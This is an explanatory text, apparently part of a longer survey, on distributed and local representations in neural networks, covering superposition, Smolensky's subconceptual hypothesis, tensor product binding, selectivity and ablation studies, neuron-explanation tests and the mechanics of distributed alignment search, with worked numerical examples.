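*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how this arises in very small networks. The researchers trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it through a rectified output. The networks kept only the most important features when many were active at once, but kept more features than they had dimensions when features were rarely active. In one case, a network placed five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

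Three features in a plane are enough to show how this works. Give them directions 120° apart:

- feature 1 is (1, 0)
- feature 2 is (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 is (−0.5, −0.87).

The state is the sum of the active features' directions. To read out a feature, the network takes the dot product of the state and that feature's direction, then rectifies the result.

| Active features | Totals before rectification | Recovered features |
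|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, the code recovers it perfectly because rectification removes the interference. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely. The code therefore depends on the nonlinearity and works only when features are sparse.

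Rotation preserves angles, so the three directions stay 120° apart in any rotated basis, and at most one of them can lie along an axis. Even a change of basis that stretches and skews the plane can align only two of them with the axes. The third is minus the sum of those two, so its coordinates would be (−1, −1).

This affects interventions. Take a base input with only feature 2 active and a source input with no active features. Feature 1 is absent from both, so copying its value should change nothing. But the base input's state has a first coordinate of −0.5, which the intervention replaces with 0. The state becomes (0, 0.87), so an intervention aimed at feature 1 lowers the network's readout of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75.

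In practice the damage may be much smaller. In a layer of 1,000 units, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a size of about 0.03, compared with 0.5 here, although many small disturbances can add up if many features are active. DAS also looks for only a few variables at a time, so it doesn't need to give every feature its own axis. It only needs a subspace that carries the variable and contains little else that matters for the task. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, instead allow more directions than dimensions. A curved change of coordinates could separate more than any rotation can, but the extra freedom makes a good match less informative.

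### Where an exact account is possible

Superposition and unit-by-unit nonlinearity both suggest that an account in terms of concepts will be less exact than one in terms of units. Smolensky (1988) stated this as a hypothesis about the mind in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*.

His subject was what he called the intuitive processor, whatever is responsible for perception, fluent speech, practised movement and expert intuition. He contrasted it with the conscious following of rules, as when a physics student works through a problem step by step. Smolensky proposed that the state of the intuitive processor is a vector with one number per unit, and that this vector changes according to a differential equation whose parameters are the connection weights. He then added two claims that matter for DAS:

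- Concepts of the kind people consciously use have distributed representations.
- Complete, formal and precise descriptions of the processor are generally tractable only at the level of units, which he called the subconceptual level.

In *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, Smolensky (1987) gave single subconceptual units a meaning too, but a finer-grained one than conscious concepts have. His 1988 example is the PDP group's model of English past tenses, which represents the word "go" as a large pattern over units for features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". We would learn very little about "go" from an accurate label for just one of these units.

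Smolensky argued that a theory could not have both simple operations and simple meanings. Conventional symbolic programs use symbols with roughly the meanings of English words, and they are powerful because they can perform almost any operation on those symbols. A connectionist network can perform only simple numerical operations. If each unit also stood for a word, and each weight represented how closely two words are associated, the network might explain how quickly people name words but could not answer questions or judge grammar. Smolensky concluded that the meanings in a connectionist network must be complex.

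The claim about precision follows from how these models work. A network's definition directly specifies only how units affect each other, so an analyst has to work out how patterns affect each other, usually by approximation. In the two-unit network above, the exact rule for A and B was easy to find because two patterns account for the whole state. In a network of 1,000 units, an analyst who follows only ten patterns leaves out 990 dimensions, any of which can affect the ten through the nonlinearities. Smolensky accepted that conceptual descriptions could still be useful, but he expected each to be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

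DAS builds on the claim about concepts, since it looks for a variable in a subspace and allows each unit to contribute to several variables. It tests the claim about precision. DAS tries to match the network to an algorithm written in conceptual terms, such as whether two objects are the same. If every interchange intervention produced the output the algorithm predicts, interchange intervention accuracy would be 100%, and the algorithm would be a formal and exact account of those interventions in terms of concepts. Researchers have found perfect alignments in some small networks trained on a single task.

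Such a result would count less against Smolensky than it first appears. He wrote "generally", so a few exceptions do not refute him, and he was talking about human intuition, for which a network trained on a small logical task is a poor stand-in. A perfect score also does not establish completeness, because it covers only the variables, inputs and outputs that the researchers chose to test. It leaves out everything else in the layer, including activity that might matter for other inputs.

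Imperfect scores are hard to interpret. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the concepts describe the network only approximately, as the hypothesis predicts, but it could also mean that the researchers proposed the wrong algorithm, chose the wrong layer, or failed to find the best rotation. High scores across many different tasks would be a problem for the hypothesis, but imperfect scores give it little support until someone rules out the other explanations.

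### The demand for real constituents

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionism had overlooked a basic fact about thought. They held that thinking is systematic, meaning that the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have others related to it in meaning. For example, someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

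Symbolic theories, which they called Classical, have a ready explanation. The mental representation of "John loves Mary" literally contains parts for John, for loving and for Mary, and the rules of thought operate on how the parts fit together. The representation of "Mary loves John" has the same parts in a different arrangement, so any system that can build one can build the other.

A connectionist network that can represent "John loves Mary" is not guaranteed to be able to represent "Mary loves John". A modeller could include a unit for the first sentence and leave out the unit for the second. Using separate units for John, loves and Mary does not help, because both sentences would activate the same three units. This is an example of the binding problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn also thought it made little difference whether a concept occupied one unit or many. A pattern labelled "John" is no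 more a part of a larger structure than a unit with that label is, and rotating the axes does not change this.

They concluded that the mind is not connectionist at the level of representations. Networks might still explain how the brain implements a symbolic system, much as electronics explains how a computer runs a program. On this view, a psychologist could treat the symbolic program as the exact account of cognition without studying the network that implements it.

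Smolensky recognized that his hypothesis would be false if networks merely implemented symbolic programs that describe their behavior exactly and completely. An exact conceptual account would then exist, contradicting his claim that precision is available only at the level of units. He denied that the intuitive processor is such a network, though he did not deny that a network could run a symbolic program.

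One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objections to the idea of a subconceptual level seems right. They noted that symbolic theories had long analyzed speech sounds, visual objects and word meanings into finer features, so the existence of such features does not favor either side. Smolensky's position therefore depends mainly on his claim about precision.

### Binding by multiplication

The denial did not explain how a network could tell the two sentences apart. Smolensky (1990) offered an explanation in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His method breaks a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them. In the string *aba*, for example, *a* fills the first and third positions and *b* fills the second. The network represents each filler and each role by a vector. To bind a filler to its role,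 it multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector, which gives their tensor product. It then adds up the tensor products for all the filler-role pairs in the structure.

Here is a binding small enough to check by hand. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (2, −1). Let the role of lover be (0.8, 0.6) and the role of beloved be (−0.6, 0.8). Each tensor product has four numbers, so the network needs four binding units:

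- John as lover: (1 × 0.8, 1 × 0.6, 2 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6) = (0.8, 0.6, 1.6, 1.2)
- Mary as beloved: (2 × −0.6, 2 × 0.8, −1 × −0.6, −1 × 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6, 0.6, −0.8)

Adding these gives the pattern for "John loves Mary". The same steps give the patterns for other sentences:

| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | −0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Mary loves John | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
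| Mary loves Mary | 0.4 | 2.8 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

John and Mary each have the same vector in every sentence, but the patterns differ between sentences. To recover the lover, the network multiplies each pair of units by the role vector for lover and adds the products. For "John loves Mary" the result is (−0.4 × 0.8 + 2.2 × 0.6, 2.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) = (1, 2), which is John. With the role vector for beloved, the result is (2, −1), which is Mary. Recovery is exact here because the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles.

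None of the four units stands for John, for Mary or for a role. The lover occupies a two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional space, and the beloved occupies another at right angles to it. DAS could find this arrangement, but a unit-by-unit search would miss it. Suppose the aim is to copy only the lover from the source, "Mary loves John", into the base, "John loves Mary". The result should be "Mary loves Mary". Replacing the content of the lover subspace produces that pattern. Copying whole units cannot, because every unit in the "Mary loves Mary" pattern has a value that it has in neither the base nor the source. Copying the third unit alone, for example, would turn the lover into (1, −1.36) and the beloved into (2, 1.52), and neither vector represents John or Mary.

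The method can require many units because it uses one binding unit for each pair of filler and role units. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, it uses 1,000 binding units, and this rises to 10,000 if the result fills one of those roles in a larger structure. Adding structures together can also bring the binding problem back. The patterns for the two-letter strings *ax* and *by* have the same sum as the patterns for *bx* and *ay*, because both pairs contain the same four bindings. Smolensky recognised that no choice of vectors can make the patterns for these four strings linearly independent.

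Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected the solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). They argued that in a symbolic system, the symbol for John is physically present whenever the symbol for "John loves Mary" is, so it can help to cause what happens next. In a tensor product, only the summed activations are physically present in the network. A mathematician can extract the vector for "John as lover" from the sum, but any vector can be split into parts in endless ways.

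Interchange interventions offer a partial answer. If replacing the content of one subspace changes the network's behavior exactly as replacing the lover should, that way of splitting the vector has a special causal connection to the network's behavior that most other ways lack. This does not address Fodor and McLaughlin's other complaint, that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, not why minds have to be. A designer can still build a network that handles "John loves Mary" and fails on "Mary loves John", and a successful alignment in one trained network does not explain why training should avoid that outcome in others.

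## What recording from and damaging single units has shown

Someone who builds a tensor product network knows where each binding is because they chose the vectors, but researchers have to locate bindings in a trained network by experiment. Two of the oldest methods, both from neuroscience, are recording which inputs activate a unit and damaging the unit to see what goes wrong. The PDP group was already damaging units in 1986.

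### A damaged word-reading network

Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter strings to 20 meanings. Thirty letter units represented the string, ten for each position. Thirty more units represented features of meaning, and each word's meaning was a random selection of about six of them. Each of 20 intermediate units was connected to all the letter units and all the meaning units. The meaning units could also influence one another, which helped the network settle on a familiar combination of features.

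After long training, the network produced the correct meaning 99.9% of the time. It had enough intermediate units to give each word its own, but each word involved many units, and each unit took part in many words. Removing any one intermediate unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words, rather than the complete loss of one. With one unit missing, the network made errors on 1.4% of 10,000 tests. If each word had depended on its own unit, removing one would have caused errors on about 5% of tests, all on the same word.

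In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced exactly the meaning of a different word. The damage left the meaning units with incomplete input, and their interactions then pushed them towards a similar but incorrect pattern. Hinton and colleagues compared this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a person with brain damage may read PEACH as "apricot". The comparison is suggestive but loose, because the network's meanings were random and therefore similar only by chance, and because the errors depended on the connections among the meaning units as well as on the shared intermediate code.

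In another test, the researchers added noise to every connection of the intermediate units. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. The starting figure was slightly lower here because they made the network respond faster. During retraining, the network improved much faster than it had from the same accuracy in its original training. It also got much better at a few words they left out of the retraining, even though the meanings of those words were unrelated to those of the retrained words.

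This happened because each weight helped to encode many words, so correcting the weights for some words also removed noise that affected the others. If each word had its own unit, practising one word would not repair the connections for another. Hinton and colleagues called this recovery "a qualitative signature of distributed representations". Strictly, the recovery is evidence about how the network stores knowledge in its weights. The network's activity was also distributed, since each word turned on many intermediate units.

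### Networks that learn selective units

Other networks do learn units that respond to just one thing. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (2017) that such units are common and that they undermine the PDP account. In his own experiments, he counted a unit as local for a category only if every member of the category activated it more strongly than any non-member did. For example, one unit in a model of short-term memory passed this test for the letter *j*.

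Bowers and his colleagues found that the memory model's training determined whether such units appeared. The model learned distributed codes when it had to recall one item at a time, but it learned local codes when it had to recall a sequence. Their explanation was the "superposition catastrophe", a relative of the binding problem. Suppose four words have these patterns over four units:

- word A is (1, 1, 0, 0)
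- word B is (0, 0, 1, 1)
- word C is (1, 0, 1, 0)
- word D is (0, 1, 0, 1).

If the network holds A and B at once by adding their patterns, the result is (1, 1, 1, 1). Adding C and D gives the same result, so the two pairs are indistinguishable. A separate unit for each word would solve the problem.

Bowers also argued that networks without symbolic machinery could not generalize beyond the range of their training. One memory model, for instance, did poorly when a letter appeared in a list position where it had never occurred in training. These observations concern networks from 2017 and earlier and are now mainly of historical interest. They also have little bearing on whether single units stand for concepts.

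David Plaut and James McClelland answered an earlier version of the argument about selective units in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010). They were replying to a 2009 article in which Bowers defended "grandmother cells", single neurons that each stand for one familiar person or thing. Their reply was mostly about brains and predates the evidence from deep networks, but several of its points apply to that evidence too.

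They pointed out that a code is local or distributed only relative to a particular set of things. In a well-known model of reading, one unit stands for *t* in the first position, another for *i* in the second, and so on. These units are local for letters. But the word *time* activates four of them, and each also responds to other words, so the units are distributed for words. Similarly, finding a unit perfectly selective for *j* does not show that the network has a unit for each word containing *j*.

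Plaut and McClelland also objected that researchers can test a neuron on only a small sample of things. In one study, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces, but it might have responded to other faces if the researchers had shown them. Another group estimated that a familiar object activates about 2 in every 1,000 neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, and that each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 objects. The region has about a billion neurons, so each object would activate about 2 million of them. The objection about small samples is weaker for small artificial networks, because researchers can often test every unit on every item.

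The two sides also disagreed about what would count against PDP. Bowers took one of its central claims to be that codes are dense and overlapping. Plaut and McClelland said that PDP doesn't specify how many units should represent something, and that learning determines this. They expected denser codes when similar inputs need similar outputs, and sparser codes when the mapping is arbitrary. In 2017 Bowers replied that if learned codes reveal what is useful for a task, then local codes must sometimes be useful. That seems right for the sequence task. His result shows that distributed codes are not inevitable, but it doesn't refute PDP as a research approach.

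Finally, a unit can respond to an input without holding the network's knowledge of it. In the reading model, the unit for *blue* becomes partly active when the input is *blur*. Plaut and McClelland suggested that the effect of removing a unit is a better sign of local knowledge. If we remove the unit for *time*, the model no longer recognizes *time* as a word, which recording from the unit could not show, however selective it is.

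### Measuring selectivity in image networks

Bowers also cited reports of selective units in deep networks, but he later co-wrote a paper showing that some of these reports were misleading. In that paper, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, a convolutional network (CNN) that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A CNN applies the same small filters at every position in an image. The researchers recorded the units' activations for 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, and found no unit that met Bowers's strict standard.

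Some units had looked like object detectors because earlier studies had considered only the images that activated them most. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 images (98%) were monarch butterflies, well above the 75% that an earlier study had required of an object detector. But the photographs included 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 were only about 5% of them, and 72 of the others didn't activate the unit at all. When the researchers lowered the activation threshold to best separate monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else.

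This last figure is partly due to the rarity of monarch butterflies. Only about one photograph in 580 showed one, so even a unit that distinguishes them fairly well will produce many more false alarms than correct detections. The unit carries information about butterflies, but someone who took its activity to mean "butterfly" would usually be wrong.

Gale and colleagues also tested a method that Bowers had cited as evidence, in which researchers generate images that activate a unit as strongly as possible. They asked volunteers whether the images for a unit had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of volunteers said yes for fewer than 5% of units in the two hidden layers tested, compared with 59% of output units, which training explicitly assigns to categories.

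AlexNet's lack of local units fits Bowers's explanation, since the network has to identify only one image at a time. However, AlexNet is also far larger than the memory models that learned local units, and Gale and colleagues acknowledged that size might explain the difference.

### Single units and random directions

Even if few units are perfect detectors, units may still be the best places to look for concepts. Testing this means comparing units with other directions in the same layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made an early comparison in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked the test images that activated a unit most strongly and looked for something the images had in common. They then did the same for random directions, each a random weighted sum of all the units in the layer.

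In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated a single unit shared features such as a diagonal stroke. The images with the strongest responses along random directions in activation space shared similar features. The researchers found the same pattern in AlexNet. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that the unit axes are no better than random ones for inspecting it. Their evidence was short rows of example images for readers to judge. They did not score how well each direction matched a concept, and they looked only at the strongest responses.

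Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a score and got the opposite result. They assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the places in the images where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the areas labelled with each concept. The score was

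IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region),

where IoU stands for "intersection over union". They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This is a low bar, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area.

The researchers then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations did less damage. The rotation removed no information, because the next layer could reverse it and give exactly the same outputs. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found that rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks it tested.

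This is good evidence that units in such layers match human concepts better than random directions do. It is consistent with the argument that applying a nonlinearity to each unit separately makes the unit axes special. It also shows that a direction's top images alone are weak evidence that it matches a concept. If a layer places similar images close together, the images furthest along almost any direction may look alike.

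The random rotation was an arbitrary choice of axes, so the result does not show that units are the best directions. DAS, by contrast, searches for a rotation that suits a particular variable. Even after the random rotation, a fifth as many concepts had detectors. A unit can also pass the IoU threshold without being reliable. Gale and colleagues examined the top-scoring "bus" units from three networks, and none reached the 75% standard when judged by its 60 most activating images.

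### Removing selective units

None of these comparisons shows whether a network relies on its selective units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* by ablation, which means fixing a unit's activation so that it no longer depends on the input. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's performance dropped. In convolutional networks, they treated each filter as one unit and ablated it at every position in the image.

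They measured each unit's selectivity with the index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active only for cats scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether removing a network's more selective units does more damage, as it should if the network depends mainly on them. In a network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost uncorrelated (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later ones. In a 50-layer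 network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others.

The researchers also found that networks that generalized well could lose more units before their performance collapsed than networks that had memorized randomly assigned labels. This is consistent with the view that good solutions spread information over many units, but other differences between the networks could also explain it.

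Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for the final classes and warned that the findings might not extend to other features. For example, a unit that detects wheels would respond to cars, trucks and aeroplanes, so its class selectivity would be low, although it might have a clear meaning and be very useful to the network.

Overall accuracy can also hide a unit's role. Suppose a network classifies 100 images from each of ten classes, and removing a unit causes ten more errors on cats but one fewer on each of the other classes. Total accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, even though accuracy on cats falls by 10. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that the damage from removing units was concentrated in particular classes and was greater than the damage from removing random directions.

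*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews ablation experiments and notes that the class impaired by removing a unit is not always the one for which the unit is selective. It also describes conflicting results, including image networks that were impaired more by the loss of units highly selective for line orientation, and some language networks that were impaired more by the loss of units selective for linguistic features. Leavitt and Morcos argued that ablation can show whether a trained network uses selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them to perform well.

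*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives a more favourable view of single units. It presents them as a way to see which visual concepts a classifier uses to recognize each type of scene and how an image generator relates objects to their surroundings, which is useful even if the network can do without any one unit.

A negative result from ablation can be hard to interpret. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2023) describes a network that distinguished trees from other things just as well after losing some units that responded to only one category. It also argues that, if brains relied on grandmother cells for recognition, doctors should sometimes see patients who can no longer recognize one face but can recognize everything else. Its authors had found no such reports. But most theories of local codes assume several copies of each unit, as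 Plaut and McClelland pointed out, so losing a few copies might have no visible effect.

### Testing written explanations of neurons

Language models allow a more specific test, because researchers have written down what many of their neurons are supposed to represent. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that Bills and colleagues had generated with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL. It sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, so it tested the best explanations rather than typical ones. Three of the paper's five authors had also helped develop DAS.

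They began by checking each explanation against the neuron's activity. To test the explanation "days of the week", they used sentences containing different days and searched for other text that activated the neuron. On average, neurons responded to 64% of the examples that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

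An explanation can get a high score and still be this inaccurate because Bills and colleagues calculated the score from only ten pieces of text. Five were chosen for activating the neuron strongly and five were chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation says "2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in the sample. If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

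1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately testing examples that the explanation covered.

They also tried to predict from several neurons at once whether a text matched an explanation. Using a probe, they combined neurons with similar explanations, and compared them with neurons chosen at random. The F1 score, which balances the two kinds of error and has a maximum of 1, rose in both cases:

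| Neurons combined | Similar explanations | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Sixteen randomly chosen neurons did almost as well as 16 neurons with relevant explanations, which suggests that information about these concepts was spread widely through the layer.

The researchers ran interchange interventions to test whether the model used this information. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers tested groups of neurons on several such tasks, including unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities.

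In most tasks, neurons chosen for their explanations had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though neurons for numbers had somewhat more. Neurons whose activity correlated closely with the relevant words had much more effect than either group. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% was still hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

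These results are strong evidence against using the explanations to decide which parts of GPT-2 XL to edit, but weaker evidence against single-unit explanations in general. Some groups of neurons, such as the correlated ones, do influence the relevant behavior, and a better method might have described them more accurately. GPT-2 XL is also an old model, and the researchers warned that neurons might behave differently in newer designs.

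### Sparse circuits in the neuron basis

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for neurons, based on a newer model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers, who include DAS co-developer Zhengxuan Wu, looked for circuits, small parts of a network that account for a particular behavior.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". The researchers measured the gap between the correct and incorrect verbs' scores. They ranked neurons by multiplying two numbers: how much a neuron's activation changes when the subject changes from singular to plural, and an estimate of how strongly the gap depends on that activation. They then kept the top-ranked neurons and set all the others to their average activations.

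They measured success by

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with no circuit) / (normal gap − gap with no circuit),

where "no circuit" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the gap is normally 4, falls to 0 with no circuit and is 3.8 with the chosen neurons, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, setting only the chosen neurons to their averages, to check that the model's preference disappeared.

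A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 460,000 in the model's feed-forward blocks, passed both tests almost perfectly. Earlier studies had found much larger neuron circuits, partly because they examined the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, where the axes are no more meaningful than other directions. Using the hidden units inside the blocks made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance then reduced them to about the size of circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

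Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups of two to six neurons, with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, led the model to name the capital of another state.

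By changing the strength of one neuron alone, Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of this kind. Huang and colleagues had found no neuron with a comparable effect. But the two studies used different models and chose their neurons differently. Huang and colleagues started from written descriptions of neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues first looked for neurons with large effects and then read their descriptions.

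The experiments also tested different properties of a neuron. Replacing a neuron's value for one year with its value for another tests whether the neuron carries information about the year, while turning a neuron up or down tests whether its level of activity affects the answer. The Llama neuron seems to help determine whether the model names a capital, but the experiment does not show that the neuron carries information about which capital to name.

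The study weakens the assumption that neurons are a poor starting point for explaining language models, but it doesn't show that each concept has its own neuron. The choice between singular and plural is still spread over 200 neurons, and the experiments did not establish what else those neurons do. The groups for the Dallas question are closer to Feldman's compact codes, but the researchers selected them by hand from a circuit more than ten times larger. They acknowledged that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and have since developed an automated method for describing them.

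### The limits of recording and ablation

Recording can show how closely a unit's activity follows a concept, if the tests include weak responses as well as strong ones. It can also rule out explanations. For example, a neuron that doesn't respond to "Thursday" does not simply represent days of the week. Recording can show that information about a concept is available from a group of units, but not which of those units, if any, the rest of the network uses.

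Ablation can show that a network depends on a unit for a particular behavior, at least under the conditions of the test. A unit's apparent importance depends partly on the value that replaces its normal activation. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

A unit may be important even if ablating it has no effect. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1 when a dog is present and 0 otherwise, and the network reports a dog when their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other still brings the sum to 1 when a dog is present, but removing both makes the network miss every dog. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

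Ablation can also make a unit's role look simpler than it is. Take the earlier network with two hidden units, h₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and h₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*. Suppose that later units calculate the rotated coordinates y₁ and y₂, and treat *p* as true if y₁ exceeds 0.5 and *q* as true if y₂ does. Setting h₁ to zero gives these results:

| Input (*p*, *q*) | Rotated coordinates after ablation | What the later units read |
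|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | both false |
| (1, 0) | (0.12, 0.32) | both false |
| (0, 1) | (0.32, 0.88) | only *q* true |
| (1, 1) | (0.44, 1.20) | only *q* true |

The network now always reads *p* as false but still reads *q* correctly. Removing h₂ instead has the opposite effect. Both statements affect both units, but the thresholds hide this overlap, so an experimenter could easily conclude that one unit represents *p* and the other represents *q*. To discover the overlap, the experimenter would have to measure the coordinates or test other directions, because removing whole units shows only which statement the network can no longer read.

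## How distributed alignment search works

DAS makes a finer change to a network than removing a whole unit. It copies part of the network's state from one input to another, and that part can be any direction or subspace. To test for one high-level variable, a researcher:

1. writes the proposed algorithm as a causal model in which the variable is an intermediate step
2. chooses a site in the network, such as one layer
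3. runs the network on a base input and a source input, and records the activation vector at the site for each
4. rotates both vectors into new coordinates
5. replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's
6. rotates the result back and lets the network finish processing the base input
7. compares the network's output with the algorithm's output when its variable takes the value from the source.

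Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the two outputs agree as often as possible. The network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen, so DAS learns only the rotation.

### The algorithm and the network as causal models

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a set of possible values, and its mechanism is the rule that calculates its value from other variables. In Geiger and colleagues' example, the algorithm takes two statements *p* and *q*, copies them into intermediate variables V₁ and V₂, and outputs "true" if both are true.

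A neural network is also a causal model, with units as its variables and with mechanisms that the weights determine. The two-unit network from earlier sections has hidden activations h₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and h₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*. Its output is

o = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8,

and it answers "true" if o is above 0. The output o is −1.80 for the input (0, 0), −0.52 for (1, 0), −1.20 for (0, 1) and 0.08 for (1, 1), so the network always answers correctly.

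An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on it. If the algorithm's input is (false, true) and a researcher sets V₁ to true, the output changes from false to true. In the network, setting h₁ to 1.34 on the same input raises o from −1.20 to 0.48, which also changes the answer to true. But no input gives h₁ a value above 0.94, so it is unclear which value of V₁ the number 1.34 corresponds to. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by copying values that h₁ takes on real inputs.

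An alignment pairs each high-level variable with part of the network and gives a rule for translating between their values. The rules for inputs and outputs are known from the start. Here, an input of 1 means true, an input of 0 means false, and a positive output o means true. The hard part is locating the intermediate variables. An obvious first guess is to pair V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂.

### Swapping a unit

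With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying only the first variable makes V₁ true in the algorithm and leaves V₂ true, so the output should be true.

In the network, h₁ changes from −0.34 to the source's value of 0.60, while h₂ stays at 0.94. The output is

0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26,

so the network answers "false". This one mismatch is enough to refute the alignment as an exact account, because an exact match has to hold for every input and every intervention that the alignment covers.

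The guess is still nearly right. Four inputs give 16 ways to choose a base and a source, and this is the only pair for which swapping h₁ gives the wrong answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 15/16, or 94%. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a swap that had no effect would still score 75%. Only four of the 16 swaps should change the answer, and the network gets three of those right.

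### Swapping a direction

Now undo the 20° rotation before making the swap, using the rotated coordinates y₁ and y₂, which equal *p* and *q*. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Copying y₁ from source to base gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is

0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08,

so the network answers "true", as the algorithm predicts. All 16 pairs now match, and the same is true when the researcher copies V₂ using y₂.

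The swap changed both units by different amounts. Copying both units in full would also have worked for this pair, but only because the base and source have the same value of *q*. With (1, 0) as the source, the algorithm still predicts "true", but copying both units also copies the source's *q* and makes the network output "false".

The network matched the algorithm, and the first test failed only because of the choice of axes. A failure to align variables with units is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm until someone has tried other directions. This example is favorable because the hidden layer is linear and nothing distinguishes the unit axes from other directions.

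### The general formula

Let h(b) and h(s) be the activation vectors at the site for the base and the source, and let R be the rotation. DAS divides the rotated space into a subspace Y₁ for the variable and a subspace Y₀, at right angles to it, for everything else. Write Proj₁ for the operation that keeps the part of a vector in Y₁ and discards the rest, and Proj₀ for the same operation with Y₀. The distributed interchange intervention replaces h(b) with

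h\* = R⁻¹[Proj₀(R h(b)) + Proj₁(R h(s))].

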